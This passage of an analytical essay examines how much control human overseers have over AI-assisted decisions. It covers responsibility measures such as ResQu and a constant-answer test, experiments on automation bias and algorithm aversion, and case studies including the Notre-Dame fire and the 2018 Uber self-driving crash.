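The score is much higher than the share of rulings the officer changed. An officer who reverses only 1% of each kind of ruling scores about 0.11.

A third officer also reverses 5% of each kind, but picks exactly the cases that the program got wrong. The score is again 0.37, because the formula doesn't take into account which answer is right. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the third officer fixes all of them. The second officer can expect to fix two or three and to reverse 47 or 48 that were right, which leaves about 95 errors. An officer who flips a coin for every applicant gets the highest possible score, 1, because the ResQu score rises with independence from the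 program and coin flips are completely independent of it.

The result also depends on what counts as the machine's output. Suppose the program recommends approval at 60 points or more, but the officer grants loans only at 65 or more. An auditor who sees only the recommendations will conclude that the officer has some control over the decisions. If the auditor also sees the points, they predict every decision and the score is 0. Douer and Meyer's general formula would give 0 here, because it takes into account all the information that the machine gathered, analysed and acted on.

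### A weapon operator with the final word

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that detects objects, classifies each as a target or a harmless lookalike, and can attack them. In one version, the system attacks an object it has classified as a target only if the operator authorises the attack. In another, it attacks unless the operator aborts. In both versions, the operator can also order an attack on an object classified as harmless, and so makes the final decision on every object.

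The score depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from lookalikes. Douer and Meyer express this ability as a *detection sensitivity*, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and for lookalikes. They try values from 0.6 (poor) to 3 (good) for both the operator and the machine, and in their main example they assume that 20% of the objects are targets.

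The operator's score falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to 0% if the machine is more than three times as sensitive. The score is close to 100% if the machine is less than a third as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the score is 40% to 60% if both are good and 60% to 80% if both are poor, since a poor machine adds little to what the operator already knows.

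A better sensor can remove most of the operator's measured responsibility without changing their authority or the computation tree. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

This result follows partly from the model's assumptions. The operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and has information that the machine lacks. Such an operator ought to defer to a much better machine, so a low score may reflect sound judgement. The operator's share is larger when the operator and the designers disagree about costs. For example, an operator who considers civilian deaths far worse than the designers did has reason to overrule even an accurate machine. With a machine three times as sensitive, the score rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if the two sides' thresholds for attacking differ by more than a factor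 of ten.

The model gives the same score to the version with authorisation and the version with a veto, because the same information flows through both. It leaves out time, so it cannot represent an operator who is too slow to abort. The scores therefore do not reflect the distinction between a gate and a switch, which Baum and Laux consider fundamental.

### Two experiments with students

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. (The paper misprints the expansion of the formula by subtracting H(X) instead of H(Y) in the numerator. The officer who reverses 5% of decisions at random would then score about 0.30.)

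In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle, and they had to accept or reject it. Defective items, 40% of the total, tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A red or green square showed whether a classification system had labelled the item good or defective. Students gained a point for each correct decision, and lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

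Half the students saw lengths that overlapped heavily, so they were poor at telling the items apart (sensitivity 1). The other half had an easier task (sensitivity 2.3). Every student worked with two systems in turn, one that classified 69% of each kind of item correctly and one that classified 87% correctly. They did 100 trials with each system, the first 50 mainly for practice.

| Inspectors | System | Predicted score | Measured score |
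|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 69% correct | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | 87% correct | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | 69% correct | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | 87% correct | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the order of the four conditions correctly and came close in two or three of them. It failed for weak inspectors with the accurate system, who should have followed it nearly always but relied heavily on their own judgement. This gave them 34 percentage points more "responsibility" than the model predicted and made their decisions worse. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the system, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the colour of the square.

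The second experiment gave 30 other students the hard task and two accurate systems. One had the same threshold as before, and the other rejected items far more readily, flagging 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones. The model predicted scores of 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and Douer and Meyer measured 43% and 85%. The students again trusted themselves too much with the first system, and they rightly relied less on the second, because its threshold reflected different priorities from theirs.

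Students also rated their own contribution, and their average ratings closely followed the measured scores. But the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. Most were studying engineering, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether an applicant repays, and never finds out about the applicants they refused.

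### From a dairy to a single decision

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure at a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that one of 30 milk tanks is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full tank as empty. The operator can check by climbing the tank, which takes 15 minutes.

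The operators estimated that 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. But an alert is correct in about 99.975% of cases, so even when the operator believes the tank is full, the probability that it is empty is 99.8%. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels, and a needless check costs about 750. In that case, the expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore always to obey the alert, and the score for this policy is 0.

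The researchers then told five employees about a case in which the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. The control-room operator among them thought that the action was mostly correct and that the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed. One of their arguments was that the operator should have called the shift supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. Little can be concluded about managers in general from five people in one factory, but this argument points to a weakness of the calculation, which compares only flushing and climbing and leaves out the option of calling the supervisor.

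ResQu averages over many cases, so it is of limited use when one decision has gone wrong. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two measures for a single event. The first compares estimates of the situation based on the machine's information alone, the person's information alone, and both combined. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's, the larger the person's share. The second measures how reasonable the person's action was, given the combined estimate.

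Their numerical example could describe a fraud alert. The probability of fraud is 72% based on the alert alone, 1% based on what the officer has seen, and 8% based on the best combination of the two. The officer therefore supplied most of the information, and the first measure comes to 79%. Given the costs in the example, dismissing the alert was entirely reasonable, even though it turned out to be correct. A rule that holds people responsible whenever they overrule a correct alert would punish this officer for a good decision.

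*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) instead calculates what share of the information in an output the human's input accounts for. An officer whose ruling is the output would score 100%, even if they copied every recommendation, because the ruling fully determines the output. ResQu gives the same officer 0 because, when the person and the machine agree, it attributes everything they have in common to the machine, whereas the 2024 measure attributes it to the person.

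Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, compare three measures on a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or defect. One counts the possible courses of the game in which an outcome occurs, another weights them by probability, and the third uses a form of entropy. The three measures give considerably different results. If applied to loan decisions, the counting measure would give equal weight to a path that one applicant in a million follows and a path that half of them follow.

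### Replacing the person with a fixed answer

A bank can also measure how often the officer's judgement changes the outcome. In this *constant-answer test*, the bank reruns a set of past applications with the officer replaced by the fixed answer "always approve", so that every proposal the program makes goes through. If Tᶠ is the procedure with the real officer and Tᶜ is the procedure with the fixed answer, the result is the share of applications x for which Tᶠ(x) ≠ Tᶜ(x).

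For the program that recommends denying 20% of applications, the test and ResQu give these results:

| Officer | Outcomes changed | ResQu score |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0% | 0 |
| Reverses 5% of each kind at random | 5% | 0.37 |
| Reverses 5% of each kind, all of them errors | 5% | 0.37 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 100% | 0 |
| Grants every loan | 20% | undefined (0/0) |

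The last two rows show how the measures differ. Douer and Meyer explain a score of 0 by saying that the same outcomes would have occurred without the human. That is true of the officer who follows every recommendation but not of the one who reverses them all, since without that officer every applicant would have received the opposite decision. A score of 0 means only that a fixed rule turns the machine's output into the ruling, and that rule may be to reverse the output.

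The test is easy to run when the officer rules on a recommendation, because the bank only needs to compare the ruling with the recommendation. A dialogue is harder to test because "always approve" doesn't answer a question like "Is the income seasonal?" The bank has to choose a fixed answer to each question, such as the most common one, and run the program again, since different answers may lead to different later questions. The result can depend on which fixed answers the bank chooses, so the bank should choose them before it sees the outcomes.

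Measuring the human's share of control also requires good records. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people share with AI agents, specifies what to store when a person approves a changed version of an agent's draft: the original, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer and the reason. An optional mark shows whether the reviewer reworded the same decision or substituted a different one. For example, a loan officer who only corrects the grammar in 300 refusal letters has edited every letter without changing any of the decisions.

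A changed outcome may be a correction or a new mistake, as the second and third rows of the table show. Gaube and colleagues say that oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces. A bank that wants to know whether its officers help would have to sort the changed outcomes into corrections and mistakes. It could, for example, give the files to a second reviewer who sees neither the recommendation nor the ruling.

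A result of zero is harder to interpret. If the program makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 applications and the officer always catches it, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such error. A careful officer who agrees with a good program also gets the same result as one who never opens the files, so the bank would still need test applications with known errors.

The test also does not measure deterrence. Suppose that branch employees used to exaggerate applicants' incomes to earn commissions, and stopped when they learned that an officer would read the files. The officer now finds nothing to correct. Replaying the applications with "always approve" changes no outcomes, because the employees prepared them expecting someone to check them. To measure deterrence, the bank would have to end the officer's review at some branches, tell the employees there, and compare their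 new applications with those from branches where the review continued.

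## What do people do in these roles?

A loan officer may have all the power a design can offer and still use it badly, for instance because they are tired or have never learned what the score means. Chiodo and colleagues group the ways in which oversight fails into five categories, ordered from the purely technical to the purely social:

- **Machine components:** the program produces biased or wrong outputs, or receives an input nobody expected.
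- **Process and workflow:** the person has too little power, time or support, or hears about a problem too late.
- **Human–machine interface:** the output is incomplete or hard to understand, or the person lacks the training to read it.
- **The person:** examples are fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to object.
- **Outside circumstances:** examples are unreasonable laws, political pressure and a poor safety culture.

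The list began with conversations in industry. Between 2020 and 2022, one author sat on the ethics board of a programme for AI start-ups, advised more than 25 of them and ran longer workshops at three other companies. The people there, many of them engineers, understood well how technology fails but tended to attribute all other failures to "human error", for which they did not feel responsible. Chiodo and colleagues divided these other failures into four categories, then compared the result with published research. They call the division pragmatic and do not report how often each kind of failure occurred, so developers can use the list to identify possible failures but not to judge which are most likely.

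They also predict which failures will be most common in each class of design. These predictions come from reasoning about the designs, so experiments on people in similar roles are useful for checking them.

### When the person can only let a result through

For trivial monitoring, Chiodo and colleagues mainly predict human failures, such as automation bias, fatigue and reluctance to halt a process. They add that this setup can hide a bad workflow, because the person may seem to have more power than they do. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, after its driver had gone 19 minutes without a task.

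An experiment with simulated drones comes close to this class. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people watch ten short videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. After each video, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action that would prevent a crash. Everyone saw six actions, but for three of the four groups an AI had greyed out all but one, two or four of them. People with one action left could only select it or let the time run out.

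People left with only one action decided faster and more accurately than the other groups, because that action was always the right one in the nine rounds that counted. But they felt less autonomous than any other group, and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. Both gaps widened over the rounds.

Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous chose more accurately, by about five percentage points for each point on a seven-point scale. It is unclear which caused which, because participants learned after every round whether they had saved the drone, and success may have made them feel more in control.

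The experiment could not show whether people with a single option notice when it is wrong, because the AI never greyed out the right action, except in a final round where all six actions led to a crash. The experiment therefore did not test the prediction about automation bias in trivial monitoring, although people who find their work meaningless may well pay less attention to it.

Some people who lack power over an AI system respond by manipulating its inputs, which the prediction leaves out. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main job was to enter information into an AI system and tell applicants what it had decided. The officers were attentive and did not trust the system too much. They disagreed with it and had no other way to correct it, so they began to enter false data to influence its decisions.

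Overseers who review decisions afterwards can also lose sight of their purpose. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors in a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and gave feedback on its behaviour.

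The tutors found the workload tolerable and felt free to organise the work as they liked. They disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality first and used it to update the assistant only once, so for most of the term it made no difference. The researchers then improved the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a way to share cases gave them a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted their impact, and the researchers concluded that no interface could remove those doubts while the feedback had no visible effect.

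Eight computer science students cannot represent overseers in general, but their case supports the point about hidden workflow failures. A manager who saw only that the tutors were bored might have blamed their motivation, when they were bored because nobody acted on what they wrote.

### One decision at the end

An endpoint action depends entirely on a single exchange. Chiodo and colleagues therefore predict that a poor interface, a late notification or too little time to react will do the most damage, and that nothing later in the process will catch a biased judgement.

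One example is the fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in Paris in April 2019. The alarm system sent the monitoring office a short message that did not give the fire's exact location. To avoid false callouts, French fire alarms never notify the fire brigade automatically, so somebody had to decide whether to call.

The employee on duty was working unsupervised on the third day of the job. The procedure was to phone a guard, who then had to make a six-minute climb to the attic to check. The guard took the wrong staircase and reached the attic of the sacristy, the building next door. The employee then rang a manager instead of the fire brigade, but could not get through. By the time the manager called back and sent the guard to the right attic, the fire was raging. No one called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first detection.

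Chiodo and colleagues find failures in every category except the machine, which had detected the fire. The message was incomplete, and a rule against automatic calls left the call to the fire brigade to an employee who had too little training and support and lacked the courage to make it. The case fits their prediction well, but they chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't test the prediction.

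It also shows that a design's class is a poor guide to its safety. The employee could have called the fire brigade at any time, and eventually someone did, but a computation tree doesn't record time. If the system had instead called the brigade after five minutes unless the employee cancelled the alarm, the employee could only have stopped the process, so the design would count as trivial monitoring, the lowest class. Yet it would probably have brought the firefighters at least 25 minutes sooner, though with more false callouts.

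False alarms are also a problem, because people stop trusting the alarms. In April 2025, two men brought guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground although an AI scanner had flagged them for a further check. Early reports blamed human error, and it later emerged that staff had not checked the men with a metal-detecting wand. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the staff were tired from screening a crowd before a match and no longer trusted the scanner, because its alarms were nearly always false. If so, their mistake was the opposite of automation bias, and a more accurate scanner might have prevented it.

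### How a ruling turns into a ratification

An endpoint action can also decay while every part of it seems to work. Suppose a loan officer receives a summary page with a score, s(x), and reads all of it at first. After several hundred applications, the officer notices that their rulings nearly always match the score. They begin to read the details only when the score is close to 60, and later not at all. Their answer to any page is now

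f(h(x)) = "approve" if s(x) ≥ 60, and "refuse" otherwise.

The officer now only approves the score, as the banks did with SCHUFA's scores. The change is easy to overlook because every file still contains a person's ruling.

The officer has good reasons for this habit. A fixed threshold is quick and treats applicants consistently. It also protects the officer, who will have to explain a default by an applicant with 55 points but will probably never hear about the good customers the threshold excluded.

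Field data suggest that people weigh the burden of departing from a rule. *Budgeting Discretion*, a 2026 study of homelessness services in St. Louis, examines cases in which caseworkers gave people different help from what a baseline rule would have assigned. To explain these overrides, it assumes that caseworkers can make only a limited number and save them for cases where they expect to do the most good. When places became free in a programme, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards it, since an override there was easier to make and drew less scrutiny. A bank that requires staff to justify in writing every departure from the score, but not decisions that follow it, should therefore expect fewer departures, including fewer justified ones.

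Even a small amount of extra work can discourage people from correcting an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI.

### How people respond to wrong advice

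Medicine offers some of the clearest experiments on automation bias because the researchers know the right diagnosis. In the summer of 2025, the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

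The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias. But physicians who received three wrong recommendations also received three fewer right ones, and the trial had no group that worked without AI. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without advice. Compared with that baseline, correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them less accurate.

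Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

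Both groups of doctors made the final decision on each case, as in an endpoint action. So automation bias is a serious problem for endpoint actions too, although Chiodo and colleagues associate it mainly with trivial monitoring.

Their emphasis on the interface has better support. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations again contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate the model usually was on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

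A better display can therefore improve decisions without giving the physician any new power. But the ratings were averages from three other language models, so the physicians may have done better by following those models' warnings rather than by scrutinising the advice more closely.

### Professionals who overrule good advice

People in similar roles sometimes err in the other direction. The largest experiment on this comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times in a row.

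The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a borrowed sum to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done at the sums, or how much that applicant had repaid. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

One group of professionals decided alone. A second received grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The third received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

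Most participants would have earned significantly more if they had followed either AI every time. But when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more readily than the generic one. As a result, the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

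The discriminatory grades still had an effect:

| Group | Preference by gender | Preference by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Women | Germans |
| Fair AI | None | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Men | Germans |

These results are compatible because a weak influence can add up. Someone who follows the advice only slightly more often than chance will barely seem to rely on it. But if the advice always favors men, hundreds of such people making twelve choices each will choose more men. An auditor who looked only at how often officers disagree with the program would judge this group highly independent and miss the discrimination.

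The participants' own preferences also mattered, equally with and without AI. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to overrule an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the experiment therefore points to failures of workflow and outside pressure as well as personal bias.

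Bias can also affect which advice people accept. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found in earlier experiments that people followed advice more when it agreed with stereotypes about a group. It did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits. The paper suggests that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the same oversight design may work better or worse depending on recent news.

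Evidence from courts also suggests that people with the final say often use it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists several studies in which judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendations. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered from information the algorithm did not use. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which a risk score for defendants awaiting trial had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

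People can benefit from a program even if they sometimes overrule it. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in a child protection agency, where an algorithm helped workers decide which cases to investigate. The workers did not follow its predictions by rote, partly because they considered other objectives, but their decisions still improved. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, the professionals did worse when they overruled the program, at least by the measure that determined their pay.

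That measure was easy to define because the experimenters had set the task. In real hiring or lending, people disagree about what a fair outcome is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that without an agreed true outcome, it is hard to show that automation bias has influenced a decision.

### Does more interaction help?

Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction as a remedy for ratification, with questions that people can't answer simply by agreeing. They expect that this interaction may still fail because people engage shallowly, tire during long exchanges, or are unsure who is responsible for what. Small biases may also accumulate over many answers, and the program may adapt to its user in unintended ways.

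The best-studied countermeasure to overreliance is to require people to make their own decision before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduces overreliance, but that people prefer and trust designs without it. A bank that wants its officers to think for themselves may therefore have to impose a procedure they dislike.

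Having an officer make a provisional ruling does not change the class of a design if the program does nothing with that ruling. The officer still answers only one real query, although they are more likely to judge the case independently.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Its participants also made an identification before receiving the AI's advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are much lower than the drop in accuracy among the radiologists, but the tasks were too different to attribute the gap to answering first.

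There is less evidence on continuous interaction. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which an AI system listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. It concludes that the value of such a system may depend on both the quality of the model and how its suggestions fit into the physician's reasoning, but it also reports signs of overreliance. The physicians received advice throughout and made the diagnosis themselves, whereas in an involved interaction the program asks questions and uses the answers.

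More material on the screen can also be a burden. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tsai and colleagues in which AI assistance substantially increased the mental effort of people verifying information, because it gave them more to read. This makes fatigue in a long dialogue plausible, and the tutors' complaints about repetition also suggest it, but neither study measured what happens as a program makes more real queries.

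None of these experiments compares the three classes directly. The drone study varied the number of options but never offered a dialogue, and the medical trials varied the advice or its display but kept the physician's role the same. These experiments therefore don't support the claim that involved interaction prevents ratification, or the claim that it causes more fatigue than it is worth.

A bank could test this by giving comparable officers the same applications, some with planted errors. One group could only release or stop the program's letters, another would rule on a summary page, and a third would answer the program's questions. The bank would need to give each group the same total time, since the third group might otherwise do better only because it spent longer on each case. The errors would have to be rare and the test would have to run for weeks, because officers would have little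 chance to become complacent if they found errors often or the test were short.

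## Who is responsible when an overseen system does harm?

Suppose the bank's program mistakes a year of parental leave for unemployment, a loan officer refuses the loan after a glance at the score, and the applicant loses a flat. The question of who is responsible can then mean three things:

- **Causal responsibility**, the only kind that ResQu and similar measures cover, lies partly with the officer, because a different ruling would have granted the loan, and partly with the programmers who caused the low score.
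- **Moral responsibility** concerns who deserves blame. It depends on what people knew and what others could fairly expect of them. An officer who gets thirty seconds per file may deserve little blame.
- **Legal responsibility** concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay. The bank may owe the applicant money even if no employee deserves blame.

### Too little blame, or too much

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person or organisation can fairly be held responsible under the usual tests. The term goes back to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias on machines that learn. If a program's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its makers and users may be unable to predict it, and it seems unfair to blame them for harm they could not foresee.

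Philosophers disagree about how common gaps in responsibility are. *In the loop, out of sync*, a study for a 2026 conference in Utrecht, reports that Köhler and colleagues argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of cases. Others reply that nobody can predict the outputs of learning systems even in principle, so the gaps are real and widespread. But a bank can know that a program is unpredictable without foreseeing any particular mistake, and it may be negligent if it uses the program anyway. A gap remains only if everyone involved took reasonable care.

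Putting a person in the loop provides somebody to hold responsible, but that person can end up taking the blame for a system they barely control. In 2019, M. C. Elish called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* also calls such a person a "liability sponge" and gives the example of social workers who use predictive algorithms. People blame these workers for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

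### The Uber crash, second by second

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to monitor the software.

The most detailed account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It reconstructed these events from the car's data and cameras:

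| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looks down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looks down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looks down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
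| 0.2 | Starts to slow down gently and sounds a warning | Watches the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the driver has taken over | Begins to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its developers also had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their drivers had occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing that way.

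Uber added the one-second pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause let the software check the hazard and gave the driver time to take over, but the software did not alert the driver when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

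The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it during tests because its radar might interfere with the radar of Uber's self-driving system. Volvo's simulations suggest the braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The driver had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The warning came too late to help, but the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

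Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue among the driver's problems, but the NTSB ruled it out and described her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop monitoring a system closely because it rarely fails. Uber had done little to prevent this. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Uber had also reduced the number of employees in each test car from two to one about five months before the crash. Its testing unit had no separate safety division at the time of the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

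The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" and Uber's poor safety procedures as contributing factors. Visual Expert criticises this division because the NTSB had itself identified Uber's failings. The division is also hard to justify by what would have prevented the death. An attentive driver probably would have prevented it, but Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If either change alone would have been enough, the driver's inattention and the faulty software each have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

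### What happened to the driver and to Uber

Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Accountability Case Study 1* (2025) quotes a list of who might be responsible, including Herzberg, the driver, the car, Uber, its safety managers and engineers, and Arizona officials. Prosecutors charged only the driver.

The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The case then went back to the first office. In September 2020, the driver was facing a charge of negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*.

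In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed part of the story, saying she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. One of them argued that, without a second employee in the car, an accident had been only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that the driver's one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

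Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, and that the law failed to hold Uber accountable "in any way or form". This is right about criminal liability but too strong overall. Vanian (2018) reports in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* that Uber settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms within two weeks of the crash. The settlement shows that the family's claim did not fall on the driver alone, although a settlement is not a court's finding of fault. Arizona's governor also banned Uber from continuing its tests there, according to Newsday.

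*The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Stamp, 2024), which Chiodo and colleagues cite, makes the narrower claim that Uber escaped all *criminal* accountability. It argues that prosecutors should have charged Uber with negligent homicide. Because the driver pleaded guilty, no court examined Uber's part in the death at trial. The NTSB's report could not replace a trial, since the agency does not assign blame and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil actions for damages.

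### Was the driver only monitoring?

Chiodo and colleagues classify the Uber car as trivial monitoring. This is correct if the computation is only the driving software, because braking, steering or accelerating switched that software off at once, so each counts as stopping it.

But the car keeps moving after the software switches off, and the driver then decides where it goes. Unlike a loan officer with only a stop button, she could have braked or steered around Herzberg. If the computation is the whole trip and its output is the car's path, the driver faced real queries throughout, because she could intervene at any moment and different interventions led to different paths. Uber's design also relied on her to intervene, since the software held back its own braking partly to let her act.

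Where the boundary is drawn affects how blameworthy the driver seems. She had full control of the car but a job that people do badly. Calling the arrangement trivial monitoring suggests instead that she had almost no control, which fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Arizona State Law Journal raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. Her instructions were to watch an empty road for the whole trip with her hands hovering over the wheel, ready for a rare event, which is harder than responding instantly.

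After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in the car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. These changes made the system safer without giving the driver any more control over the software's decisions.

### Do more questions blur responsibility?

Chiodo and colleagues claim an "unavoidable trade-off" between explaining a system and assigning responsibility for what it does. Each real query makes the process easier to explain, but it also mixes the person's contribution with the machine's, so it is harder to tell who caused a bad result. They argue that even complete logs may not solve this problem, because the person's answers change what the machine does next and the machine's questions change how the person sees the case.

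The paper's first version also argued that involved interaction is harder to predict because it has more branches, and it equated predicting what will happen with explaining what has happened. The second version rightly drops this argument. People can follow a chess game afterwards from a list of its moves, even though they couldn't have predicted it from the opening position. The argument also implied that involved interaction is harder to explain, which contradicts half of the trade-off.

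The rest of the claim can be tested with the small loan program about seasonal income. Suppose the officer said the income was seasonal and the applicant's savings did not cover the slack months, so the program approved half the amount. The machine in the paper's model is deterministic, so the same answers always produce the same result. An investigator can therefore change one answer in the log and run the program again.

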